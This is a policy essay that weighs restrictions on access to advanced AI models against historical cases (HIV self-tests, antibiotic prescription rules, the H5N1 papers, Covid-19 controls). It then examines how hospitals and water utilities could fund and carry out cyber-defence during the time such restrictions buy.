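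The advisers heard an estimate that the test could prevent more than 4,000 infections in its first year, about 8% of the American total. Parloff calls the figure "squishy". Multiplying it by 24 years would also be wrong, because early tests were less accurate and a diagnosis was less useful before good treatment existed. The restriction probably did more harm in later years, even as the reasons for it weakened.

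Trials have since confirmed that self-tests reach more people. Witzel, Eshun-Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the effects of HIV self-testing to standard HIV testing*, combined ten trials among high-risk groups and found that people offered self-tests were 1.45 times as likely to get tested. Njau, Damian and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of HIV self-testing on the uptake of HIV testing*, found that people offered self-tests in African trials were about three times as likely to get tested. The six African trials that measured social harm recorded ten cases related to self-testing.

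Harm was more common in some other studies. *Implementation outcomes of HIV self-testing in low- and middle- income countries* reports coercion among 2% to 9% of users and rates of violence from zero to 10.5%. *Understanding experiences of potential harm among MSM (cis and trans)* (Witzel, Nicholls and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of 10,111 men in England and Wales that found some kind of harm among 4% of those who answered its final survey. At most half of any group answered, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

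More testing did not always lead to more diagnoses either. The trial in England and Wales found no significant increase, whereas an American trial described in *Comparing the Effects of Oral HIV Self-Testing* found infections in 1.9% of the self-test group and 0.8% of the others.

The ten-trial review also found that people who tested positive at home were 17% less likely to go on to medical care. One African trial reduced this problem without taking self-tests away from anyone, by offering to start treatment at home. The offer nearly tripled the number of people who began treatment.

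Parloff's most useful criticism is that the FDA discouraged companies from running the trials that could have tested its fears. A restriction like this can last long after the reasons for it have gone, because nobody collects the evidence that would end it. AI companies that filter answers to ordinary medical or biological questions could avoid the same mistake by giving some users fuller answers in a controlled trial. Active Site did something similar when it gave novices unfiltered models in a supervised laboratory.

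### Antibiotics and the people without a doctor

A home HIV test works equally well however many people use one, but antibiotics become less effective with use, because each use kills susceptible bacteria and leaves more room for resistant ones. Taking one needlessly makes it slightly less useful to everyone else. Many countries therefore require a prescription, but pharmacies often sell antibiotics without one.

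*Assessing the impact of law enforcement to reduce over-the-counter (OTC) sales* (Jacobs, Robertson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 15 studies of countries that tried to enforce such rules. The table shows results from Latin America in daily doses per 1,000 people.

| Country | Enforcement | Immediate change in sales | Later trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | Pharmacies kept prescriptions and faced inspections; publicity; pharmacists helped design the measures | −5.56 | Use began to rise again within a few years |
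| Brazil | Pharmacies kept prescriptions and faced inspections | −1.35 | Sales kept rising |
| Mexico | As in Brazil, plus publicity | −1.17 | Sales kept falling, as before |
| Colombia | Publicity | −1.00 | Sales kept falling, as before |
| Venezuela | Pharmacies kept prescriptions and faced inspections | None | Sales kept rising |

Chile had the broadest campaign and the largest fall in antibiotic consumption. Venezuela's rules covered only three groups of antibiotics, according to *Impact of Over-the-Counter Restrictions on Antibiotic Consumption in Brazil and Mexico*, so customers could buy others. Sales of penicillins, which the rules did not cover, rose. AI users could similarly switch models if only some were restricted.

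Most of the benefit came at once. *Prohibition of OTC sales of antibiotics not sufficient to promote appropriate use* (2013), from Mexico's public-health institute, INSP, puts the immediate fall at about 24% in Brazil and 12% in Mexico. *Country data on AMR in Brazil* includes an estimate that 46% of Brazilian sales were made without a prescription before the 2010 law. If both Brazilian figures are right, many customers must have obtained prescriptions or found a pharmacy that still didn't ask for one.

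In Bosnia and Herzegovina, researchers posed as patients with a urinary infection. In 2010, 58% of the pharmacies they visited sold them antibiotics without a prescription, and in 2015 only 18.5% did. Yet national sales fell only slightly, from 17.6 to 16.8 daily doses per 1,000 people. Enforcement changed what pharmacists did but may not have changed how many antibiotics people took.

The rules were meant to curb resistance, but the evidence on whether they did is mixed. One Brazilian study in the review by Jacobs and colleagues found that resistance did not fall along with sales, but it used bacteria from a single hospital. A later study examined more than 400,000 samples from the São Paulo area and found that resistance dropped substantially after the law took effect, according to AMR Insights' *Effect on Antimicrobial Resistance of a Policy Restricting Over-the-Counter Antimicrobial Sales*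 (2021). The larger study deserves more weight, although other changes in the same years could have contributed to the drop.

Prescription rules for antibiotics are hardest on people who cannot easily see a doctor. Jacobs and colleagues warn that strict enforcement could reduce access in rural areas and among the poorest patients, who often go to a pharmacy first. But the studies they reviewed measured sales, resistance and pharmacists' behaviour, and did not count patients who went untreated. Total sales don't show whether the people who stopped buying needed the drugs. Suppose 1,000 people buy antibiotics without a prescription, and 300 of them need the drugs. A rule that stops half of each group cuts sales by 500, which looks like a success, but leaves 150 sick people without treatment. In Anderljung and Hazell's terms, the rule's targetedness is 1, meaning it is no more precise than turning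 customers away at random.

Lack of treatment is already a serious problem in many of these countries. *Mitigating inequitable access to appropriate antibiotics in low- and middle-income countries* cites an estimate that adequate access to antibiotics could prevent 445,000 deaths from pneumonia a year among children under five. *Estimated undertreatment of carbapenem-resistant Gram-negative bacterial infections* (Mishra, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2025) covers infections that resist carbapenems, which are often last-resort antibiotics. It estimates that in eight countries in 2019, only 6.9% of the patients who needed one of the few remaining drugs got one. Neither estimate shows how many people went untreated because of prescription rules. Poor diagnosis and a lack of supplies also keep people from treatment, so a country can overuse antibiotics even while many patients who need them go without.

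A prescription rule works well where patients can get a prescription. Vetted access to AI similarly depends on users having an employer or professional body to vouch for them, and people without one may lose a tool they need. The reason for the restriction is different, though, because using an AI model doesn't normally make it less effective for the next person. Open-source maintainers' time is a closer parallel, since careless users can exhaust it with AI-written bug reports even if none of them intends harm.

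### The bird-flu papers

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, reported versions of the H5N1 bird-flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists often use ferrets to study human flu. H5N1 rarely infected people, but about 60% of those with confirmed infections had died. The teams, which had American government funding, submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

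That December a board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended publishing the general findings but not the details needed to repeat the work. It had never before asked for details to be withheld. The journals had the final decision, and they delayed the papers while the government looked for a way to share the details with scientists who needed them. Officials struggled to find one, partly because of export controls and freedom-of-information law.

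In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a further delay. In March the American board examined revised versions and changed its advice, supporting publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to six. Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government, which granted it in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, so the details stayed unpublished for about six months after the board's first recommendation.

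About 40 flu researchers had agreed in January to stop such experiments for 60 days, and they extended the pause to a year. In October 2014, the US government separately paused new funding for certain experiments that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, after creating a system for reviewing the riskiest proposals one at a time.

Supporters of publication say it helped health agencies recognise worrying changes in viruses from birds. Critics, including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, doubt that surveillance is fast or complete enough for this to make much difference, and think safer research could answer many of the same questions. The researchers who paused their work said they had used the time to explain the work's benefits and safety measures and to let governments review their rules. Some scientists objected that the pause slowed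 preparation for a natural pandemic. Michael Osterholm, a member of the American board, complained that the board's March meeting had been one-sided.

Neither side can prove its main claim. Nobody is known to have used the papers in an attack, but few people would have had the skill and equipment to do so. No one has shown that publication prevented a pandemic, either. The delay's clearest achievements were giving the board time to reconsider and leading governments to review such research more carefully. If the journals had published at once, nobody could have withdrawn the details.

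The dispute also shows why a system for sharing sensitive results has to exist before anyone needs it. In 2012 the practical options were to publish everything or to withhold the details from nearly everyone. The researchers who tested DNA-screening software against AI-designed proteins had a better option, because IBBIS could release their data in tiers.

### Covid-19 and the use of bought time

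The bird-flu researchers chose to pause, whereas governments imposed restrictions on whole populations during the Covid-19 pandemic, often before anyone had a vaccine. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares those restrictions to limits on access to AI models, because both gain time without removing the danger. It describes China's exit from its "zero-Covid" policy as a warning against relying on time alone for safety.

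China suppressed COVID-19 for most of three years with travel controls, mass testing and lockdowns, then abandoned most of these measures in December 2022. Its vaccines were less effective than the mRNA vaccines used in many other countries, and many of its oldest people had not had enough doses. New Zealand also kept the virus out for long periods, but it vaccinated most adults before letting the virus spread. Hong Kong lost control of an outbreak in early 2022, while many of its older residents were still unvaccinated.

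| Place and start of the main wave | Vaccination of older people | Deaths | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, February 2022 | Nearly all people over 65 had two doses | About 2,400 recorded by the end of 2022 | About 50 |
| Hong Kong, January 2022 | About half of people aged 60 or over had two doses | About 9,000 recorded by the end of May | About 120 |
| China, December 2022 | About two-thirds of people over 80 had completed a first course, and 40% had a booster | An estimated 1.87 million in two months | About 130 |

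The estimate for China comes from a 2023 paper by Hong Xiao and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open*. They inferred extra deaths among people aged 30 or over from university obituaries and internet searches, so the estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.71 million to 4.43 million. China's government reported about 60,000 hospital deaths in the first five weeks. The New Zealand and Hong Kong figures count recorded Covid-19 deaths, so they are not strictly comparable with the estimate for China.

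China's losses came partly from low vaccination and partly from the government suddenly lifting its controls in winter. Most of the population caught the virus within weeks, which overwhelmed hospitals. A slower reopening could have spread out the cases. But Hong Kong's experience suggests that vaccinating older people mattered a great deal. About 70% of the people aged 60 or over who died there in the first months of 2022 were unvaccinated, even though vaccines had been available for nearly a year.

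China's delay still had some value. The United States, which never suppressed the virus, had recorded about 1.1 million Covid-19 deaths by early 2023, or roughly 330 per 100,000 people. That is more than twice the central estimate for China's exit wave and slightly above the top of that estimate's range. By the time most Chinese people caught the virus, many had some protection from vaccines and doctors knew more about treatment. The government could have saved many more lives by using the last year of restrictions to vaccinate older people.

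The length of a delay is therefore a poor measure of its value. China had about two years between its first vaccines and its reopening, longer than New Zealand had, but gave less protection to the people most likely to die. A better measure of an AI restriction would be how many vulnerable hospitals and water companies have working protection when it ends, rather than how many months it lasted or how many organisations received access.

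### When the threat can choose its target

Each of the four restrictions burdened different people, and only one was meant to stop someone who might be planning a mass attack.

| Case | Who bore the cost of the restriction | What could be reversed | Intelligent adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home HIV tests | People who would not visit a clinic, and partners they infected | The ban, but not the infections | Only in individual cases, such as a violent partner |
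| Antibiotics | Patients without easy access to a doctor | The rules, but not deaths from lack of treatment; resistance may also persist | No, though bacteria evolve |
| Bird-flu papers | Flu researchers, and anyone their work might have protected | The delay, but not publication | Possibly a terrorist or hostile state |
| Covid-19 | Everyone under restrictions, especially those who lost work or schooling | The restrictions, but not all of the lost schooling and income | No, though the virus evolved |

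Partial protection may be worth much less against AI misuse than against a disease, because people can adapt deliberately. Bacteria and viruses can get around human defences only by chance mutation and selection, while a person misusing AI can read a government's plan, look for an unguarded hospital or wait for a restriction to end.

Vaccinating 90% of a population can also protect some of the other 10%, because the virus has fewer people to spread through. Patching 90% of computers may instead direct attackers to the rest, because attackers can scan for computers without the patch. Suppose 900 of 1,000 organisations have installed a patch, and an attacker has time for 50 attempts. If the attacker chooses targets at random, about five attempts will reach an unprotected organisation. If the attacker scans first, all 50 can.

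Reassuring trial results are also less reliable when the risk comes from an intelligent adversary. A trial with several thousand users can measure how often HIV self-testing leads to violence between partners, because that harm is common enough to appear. If one AI user in a million would attempt a mass killing, a trial with 10,000 random users would have only about a 1% chance of including such a person, who would probably hide the plan anyway. The HIV trials are good evidence against withholding useful information for fear that people will misunderstand it or react badly, but they provide little evidence about whether to release a capability that one determined person could use to kill thousands.

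Unlike viruses, people can be afraid of getting caught, so identity checks, monitoring and prosecution may deter someone from attempting an attack. Police may also find a group while it is still preparing. Neither is possible with a disease, so health officials had to rely on limiting its spread and protecting the people it might reach.

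## Whether institutions can use the time, and whom they protect

A small American water utility usually has one to three technical employees, who each do several jobs, according to MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026). Suppose one of them gets access to a restricted AI model and uses it to find 40 flaws in the software that runs the pumps. Someone has to decide which flaws matter, get the manufacturer to write patches, and test those patches on similar equipment. Managers then have to let engineers stop a working pump to install them. If nobody has time for this work, the flaws remain and the utility's defences don't improve.

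Managers have good reasons to be careful about changing a system that works. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update that crashed computers at airports, banks and hospitals around the world. It caused losses of more than A$1 billion in Australia alone, according to *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025). Ee and Kraprayoon point out that a hospital also needs people who understand a new AI tool well enough to supervise it, and that this knowledge takes time to build.

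OpenAI acknowledged the problem in September, when it promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help to water and power companies, local governments, small banks and other organisations with few security staff. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) says that access is only useful with training and support. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) describes the billion as credit that OpenAI wants customers to use on its own products within six months, so a utility can't spend it on hiring a second technician.

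### Triage, translation and distribution

Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to lead a much broader effort during the adaptation buffer, the period before attackers get the same capabilities. They divide the work into triage, translation and distribution.

Triage means deciding whom to help first. A government could start with companies that already protect many others, such as cloud providers, or with the places where an attack would do the most damage. These approaches can lead to different choices, since a remote water plant may be vital to its town but connected to nobody else. "Critical infrastructure" is too broad to decide who comes first, because in the United States it includes shopping malls. Ee and Kraprayoon would give priority to energy, water, transport and communications, and would also consider how long each service takes to recover. A power grid with good fail-safes may be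 back within hours, whereas a damaged water plant could take days.

They would also protect software that many organisations share. Attackers recently slipped malicious code into LiteLLM, a package that many AI agent systems depend on, and stole credentials from people who installed it.

Translation means turning a general AI model into a tool that a particular kind of organisation can use. The US government's UPGRADE programme is trying to do this for hospitals, which have many kinds of medical equipment and cannot simply switch it off for repairs. ARPA-H, which runs the programme, has committed up to $43 million to ten teams, according to its *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats*.

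Some of the teams are building tools that find flaws in medical devices and write fixes automatically. Others are making digital twins, which are detailed software copies of the equipment, so that hospitals can test a fix before applying it to the real machine. If a manufacturer offers no patch, the hospital may be able to change its network to keep intruders from reaching the device. ARPA-H wants hospitals to secure vulnerable equipment in days instead of months. The teams receive money only if they meet milestones, and they have yet to show that ordinary hospitals can work that fast.

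Distribution means getting the finished tools working in the places that need them. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest sending engineers to work alongside hospital and utility staff, perhaps through a national service programme that trains people for the job. Without such help, a rural hospital has to compete with banks for the same few specialists.

### Why organisations spend too little

Security is often what economists call a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they have paid for it. A hospital that keeps intruders out also protects the laboratories and clinics connected to its network, but the hospital pays the full cost. Bengio and colleagues observe that organisations may invest too little in resilience because so much of the benefit goes to others.

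The problem is worst where everyone's safety depends on the weakest member. Suppose ten hospitals share a records system, and an intruder who gets into one can reach them all. Protecting each hospital costs $60,000. If all ten pay, they spend $600,000 and avoid $1 million in expected losses, or $100,000 each, but if even one doesn't pay, the others' spending prevents none of those losses.

Each hospital has to guess what the other nine will do. If each of the others is 95% likely to pay, independently of the rest, there is a 63% chance that all nine will. A hospital's own $60,000 then brings an expected benefit of $63,000, so paying is barely worthwhile. If the others are only 90% likely to pay, the chance falls to 39% and the expected benefit to $39,000, and a manager who considers only their own hospital's losses will keep the money.

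If nine hospitals are willing to pay but the tenth can't afford to, each of the nine could put about $6,700 towards its bill and still come out more than $33,000 ahead. Real networks are rarely this fragile, because a hospital can separate its most important systems from its neighbours'. But where hospitals depend on one another, a rich hospital may protect itself best by paying a poor one's bill.

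### What governments and companies have spent

American public spending on these defences has mostly fallen. The main civilian agency for this work is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies, local governments and federal departments. Its funding fell from $2.87 billion in the 2025 budget year to $2.61 billion in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis*, and the administration wants $2.49 billion for 2027. Between September 2024 and March 2026, the agency's staff fell by about a third, from 3,395 people to 2,285.

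The White House says that CISA had become involved in censorship, and that the cuts would return it to its core mission and remove duplicate programmes. ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’* puts the proposed 2027 cut at about $700 million. That is far more than the Congressional Research Service's figures imply, perhaps because the two use different baselines. Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by early December.

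Small organisations have lost some of their help with security. *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) reports that CISA stopped offering infrastructure operators six kinds of free security assessment in late August. The agency called the assessments redundant, but James Lewis, a cybersecurity policy specialist, told McKay about water utilities with a dozen employees, where one person handles security in their spare time. CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same* reports that two centres that share warnings with state and local governments also lost federal funding. OpenAI has since started a pilot with one of them, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, to train public-sector and water-system defenders.

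Funding has also been unreliable. In March 2026, during a government shutdown, CISA's acting director said 60% of the workforce was on furlough. The agency could do little beyond responding to imminent threats, according to Semafor's *Hackers hit Patel email while cyber defenses weakened by shutdown*. Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026) describes a January spending agreement that included money to fill critical posts, but Congress did not pass most of the Department of Homeland Security's budget until April 30. By autumn, CISA was promising to hire hundreds of people.

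Biological defence has had similar trouble. In 2026 Congress broke up the homeland security department's office for countering weapons of mass destruction, which had received $409 million the year before. It divided about $374 million among other parts of the department and moved a centre that monitors biological threats to the department's headquarters. The administration now proposes moving that centre again, to the cybersecurity agency, CISA. In August 2025 the US health department announced that it would wind down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, which are among the quickest to redesign for a new virus.

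Several new programmes began in the second half of 2026, many of them with private money or help.

| Programme | Who runs it | What it offers | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | OpenAI | Subsidised AI models, training and technical help | $1 billion, mostly to be used within six months |
| Project Watershed 250 | Federal government, Texas and companies | Free assessments, help with repairs, and defensive tools | Water utilities in Texas that choose to take part |
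| Project Lifeline 250 | Federal government, South Carolina and companies | Free network protection and backup technology | Rural hospitals in one state, for six months |
| Community Cyber Resilience Foundation | Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute | Free security tools, installation and training | $10 million for up to 500 utilities |

MeriTalk's *ONCD Launches 6-Month Rural Hospital Cyber Pilot in South Carolina* reports that officials hope the pilot will produce methods that work across the country. The foundation in the last row offers much of what a small utility lacks, including people to install the tools. But Greig (2026), in *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity*, notes that 97% of American utilities are small enough to qualify. The United States has about 100,000 water districts, so even if all 500 places went to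 them, the programme would reach one in 200. If it filled every place, it would spend an average of $20,000 per utility.

Confidence also varies between regions. Bengio and colleagues cite a World Economic Forum survey of 409 people in 57 countries. In Europe and North America, 15% lacked confidence in their country's ability to respond to a major attack on critical infrastructure, compared with 36% in Africa and 42% in Latin America. These figures reflect respondents' opinions, which may not match how prepared their countries are.

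### The Year 2000 repairs

Institutions have met a deadline for a huge repair before, when they fixed software ahead of the year 2000. For decades, programmers had saved memory by storing only the last two digits of each year, so many programs would have read 2000 as 1900. Some failed early, and in 1997 a grocer in Michigan sued over tills that crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000.

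The US government told its agencies to fix the Y2K bug in their most important systems by the end of March 1999. About 92% of those systems were ready by then, and nearly all were by December. Financial regulators made public companies report on their preparations, and Congress gave some legal protection to firms that shared information about the problem in good faith. Americans spent roughly $100 billion on the repairs, and estimates of worldwide spending ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion.

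Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000. The United States lost some data from its spy satellites for several hours, and a hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. People soon asked whether the money spent on preparing had been necessary. The economist John Quiggin has argued that much of it was not, because countries such as Italy, and many small businesses, did far less and also had few failures. In his view, many organisations could have waited to see what broke and then fixed it.

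Defenders of the programme, including John Koskinen, who led the American effort, replied that the countries that started late depended less on old computer systems and could use repairs that others had paid for. Both sides are probably partly right. Banks and governments had found real errors in essential systems, while other organisations spent heavily on checking equipment that barely used dates. Nobody knows what would have failed without the work, so the small number of failures in January does not show how much work was needed. CISA has the same difficulty when it asks for money, because it cannot identify the attacks that its assessments prevented.

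The Y2K repairs had two advantages that preparations for AI misuse lack. Everyone knew the deadline years in advance, and no manager could postpone it. There was also no adversary adapting to the repairs, so a program that passed its tests in 1999 would work in 2000. Nobody knows exactly when an open-weight model will match a restricted one, but a regulator can set a deadline for a particular repair, as American agencies have done for replacing old encryption.

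### Measuring readiness

Judging whether a country has used its time well requires measuring how prepared it is. The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework by Gandhi and colleagues would do this with indicators in three categories. Vulnerability covers the background conditions that make a society easier to harm. Coping capacity is its ability to respond and recover straight after an attack, and adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures that reduce future harm. The researchers tried the framework on Australia, using public data.

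| Category | A finding on cyberattacks | A finding on chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 30.5% of businesses with ten or more employees had experienced attacks, against 19.5% across wealthy countries | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an average of 4.6 |
| Coping capacity | A national centre responds to incidents around the clock | Only two of six Queensland hospitals surveyed had trained for such an attack in the past year |
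| Adaptive capacity | 15% of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024 | No law requires suppliers to screen DNA orders |

Gandhi and colleagues did not combine these findings into a score. They had no standard for how much readiness is enough, and no agreed way to weigh hospital beds against security practices. Some of the data were old or sparse. One entry was a B-minus that the AI model Claude gave Australia's emergency health plan.

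International rankings can also mislead. A United Nations agency puts Australia in its top group for cybersecurity, although most of the country's government bodies fell short of their own rules. The Global Health Security Index, which supplied much of the biological data, ranked the United States first in 2019, shortly before Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans. A country may earn points for a plan that nobody can carry out. Patch adoption rates, which Gandhi and colleagues also suggest using, better reflect what institutions actually do, and a government could also measure how long a hospital takes to restore its systems in a drill.

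The researchers suggest that AI companies could also use such assessments to decide how strict a model's safeguards should be in each country. This may work for harms that stay local, but it would work badly for hacking, because an attacker in a well-defended country, where safeguards would be looser, could use the model against a hospital in a poorly defended one.

### Who gets left out

Even an accurate measure of need does not help an organisation that cannot get the tools. Ee and Kraprayoon note that the first members of Anthropic's Glasswing programme were mostly large American firms. Starting with them made sense for repairing widely used software, but most hospitals, ports and utilities had to wait for others to make the repairs.

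The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that gated releases and export controls let a few companies and American agencies decide who may use the best AI, and take money and attention away from patching and other defences. It adds that officials could use safety rules to punish a company they dislike, and notes that the government tightened its control of Anthropic's models soon after a public dispute over the military's use of Claude.

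Users may not know that a company has limited what they can do. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it sent certain requests to a weaker model. It told users when this happened, unless its system had flagged them as possibly using the answers to train another model. AI researchers objected, and two days later Anthropic apologised and made those cases visible too. A defender who unknowingly receives a weaker answer may wrongly conclude that a system is safe.

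Other countries also have reason to worry, because the American order that cut off foreign users in June showed that they could lose access to a model overnight. The Stimson Center expects some to choose Chinese models instead, which would reduce American influence without reducing the danger of misuse.

The claim that restriction takes money from resilience is harder to support. Restriction did not cause the largest cuts. CISA had already lost a third of its staff by March 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and the White House gave other reasons. Limiting access to a model also costs a government fairly little, though it may still make politicians feel that they have dealt with the problem. The Stimson Center itself accepts that temporary limits may have been right for Mythos.

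Wider access would not necessarily help the organisations that selective programmes leave out. Ee and Kraprayoon warn that cheaper attacks also threaten hospitals and utilities that were once too obscure to attack. Suppose a company releases a model to everyone, and 50 of 1,000 water utilities have the staff to use it. Those 50 may become safer, but all 1,000 face attackers who also have the model. The unfairness of selective access is therefore a better argument for giving the other 950 practical help than for giving everyone the model at once.

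The complaint about power remains, because a company that chooses its partners wisely may still have too much say over who can defend themselves, particularly if those it refuses cannot appeal.

### Ways to share the cost

Somebody has to pay for the staff, testing and equipment that small organisations lack. The main options differ in who pays and how soon the help arrives.

| Approach | Who pays | Advantage | Drawback |
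|---|---|---|---|
| Government procurement | Taxpayers | Gives companies a reason to build tools for a small market | Can be slow, and a tool made for a government office may not suit a clinic |
| Subsidies | Taxpayers or donors | Reach organisations that cannot pay | Protection may lapse when the money runs out |
| Liability | Whoever the law holds responsible | Makes that party count other people's losses | Compensation comes after the harm, and a small utility may be unable to pay |
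| Security providers | Customers, unless someone subsidises the service | One team can protect many organisations | A mistake at the provider can affect all its customers |

Security companies have had little reason to design products for small utilities, which have little money and very different systems. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that governments promise to buy tools for their own networks if the tools perform well enough. The promise would cost nothing if no tool met the standard. But the requirements would have to cover water pumps and medical devices, or the tools might protect only office computers.

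Subsidies can arrive sooner. *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, from IAPS, recommends grants, training, free services like CISA's, and rewards for AI companies that give priority to important defenders. The cheapest subsidy for an AI company to give is credits for its own models, but small utilities are least able to use these on their own. A grant that also covered a technician's salary for three years would leave the utility with someone who knew its systems. Participants in the conference MeriTalk covered suggested asking data-centre companies to contribute, since those companies depend on local water supplies to cool their computers.

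Liability works best when it falls on someone who could have prevented the harm and can afford to pay. A software maker that ignores a known flaw fits this description better than a town of 2,000 people whose water company could not install the patch. The same reasoning could apply to an AI company that releases a model with carelessly designed safeguards. Insurance can spread the cost, and an insurer may charge a hospital less if it keeps offline backups. But if the weakest organisations pay the highest premiums, they will have even less to spend on repairs.

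For many of them, sharing a security provider is probably the most practical choice. Suppose 100 utilities can each spare $10,000 a year, and an engineer costs $150,000. By pooling their money, they could employ six engineers all year, whereas each utility alone could hire one for less than four weeks. The shared engineers could use a restricted model on the utilities' behalf, as OpenAI's security partners already do for their customers.

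The provider then becomes a valuable target. Ee and Kraprayoon cite the security firm Mandiant's finding that the four flaws attackers exploited most in 2024 were all in devices at the edge of a network, many of them bought by companies for protection. A trusted supplier can also do a lot of damage by accident, as CrowdStrike did with its faulty update. A water company that hands its security to a provider therefore still needs offline backups and staff who can run the pumps by hand.
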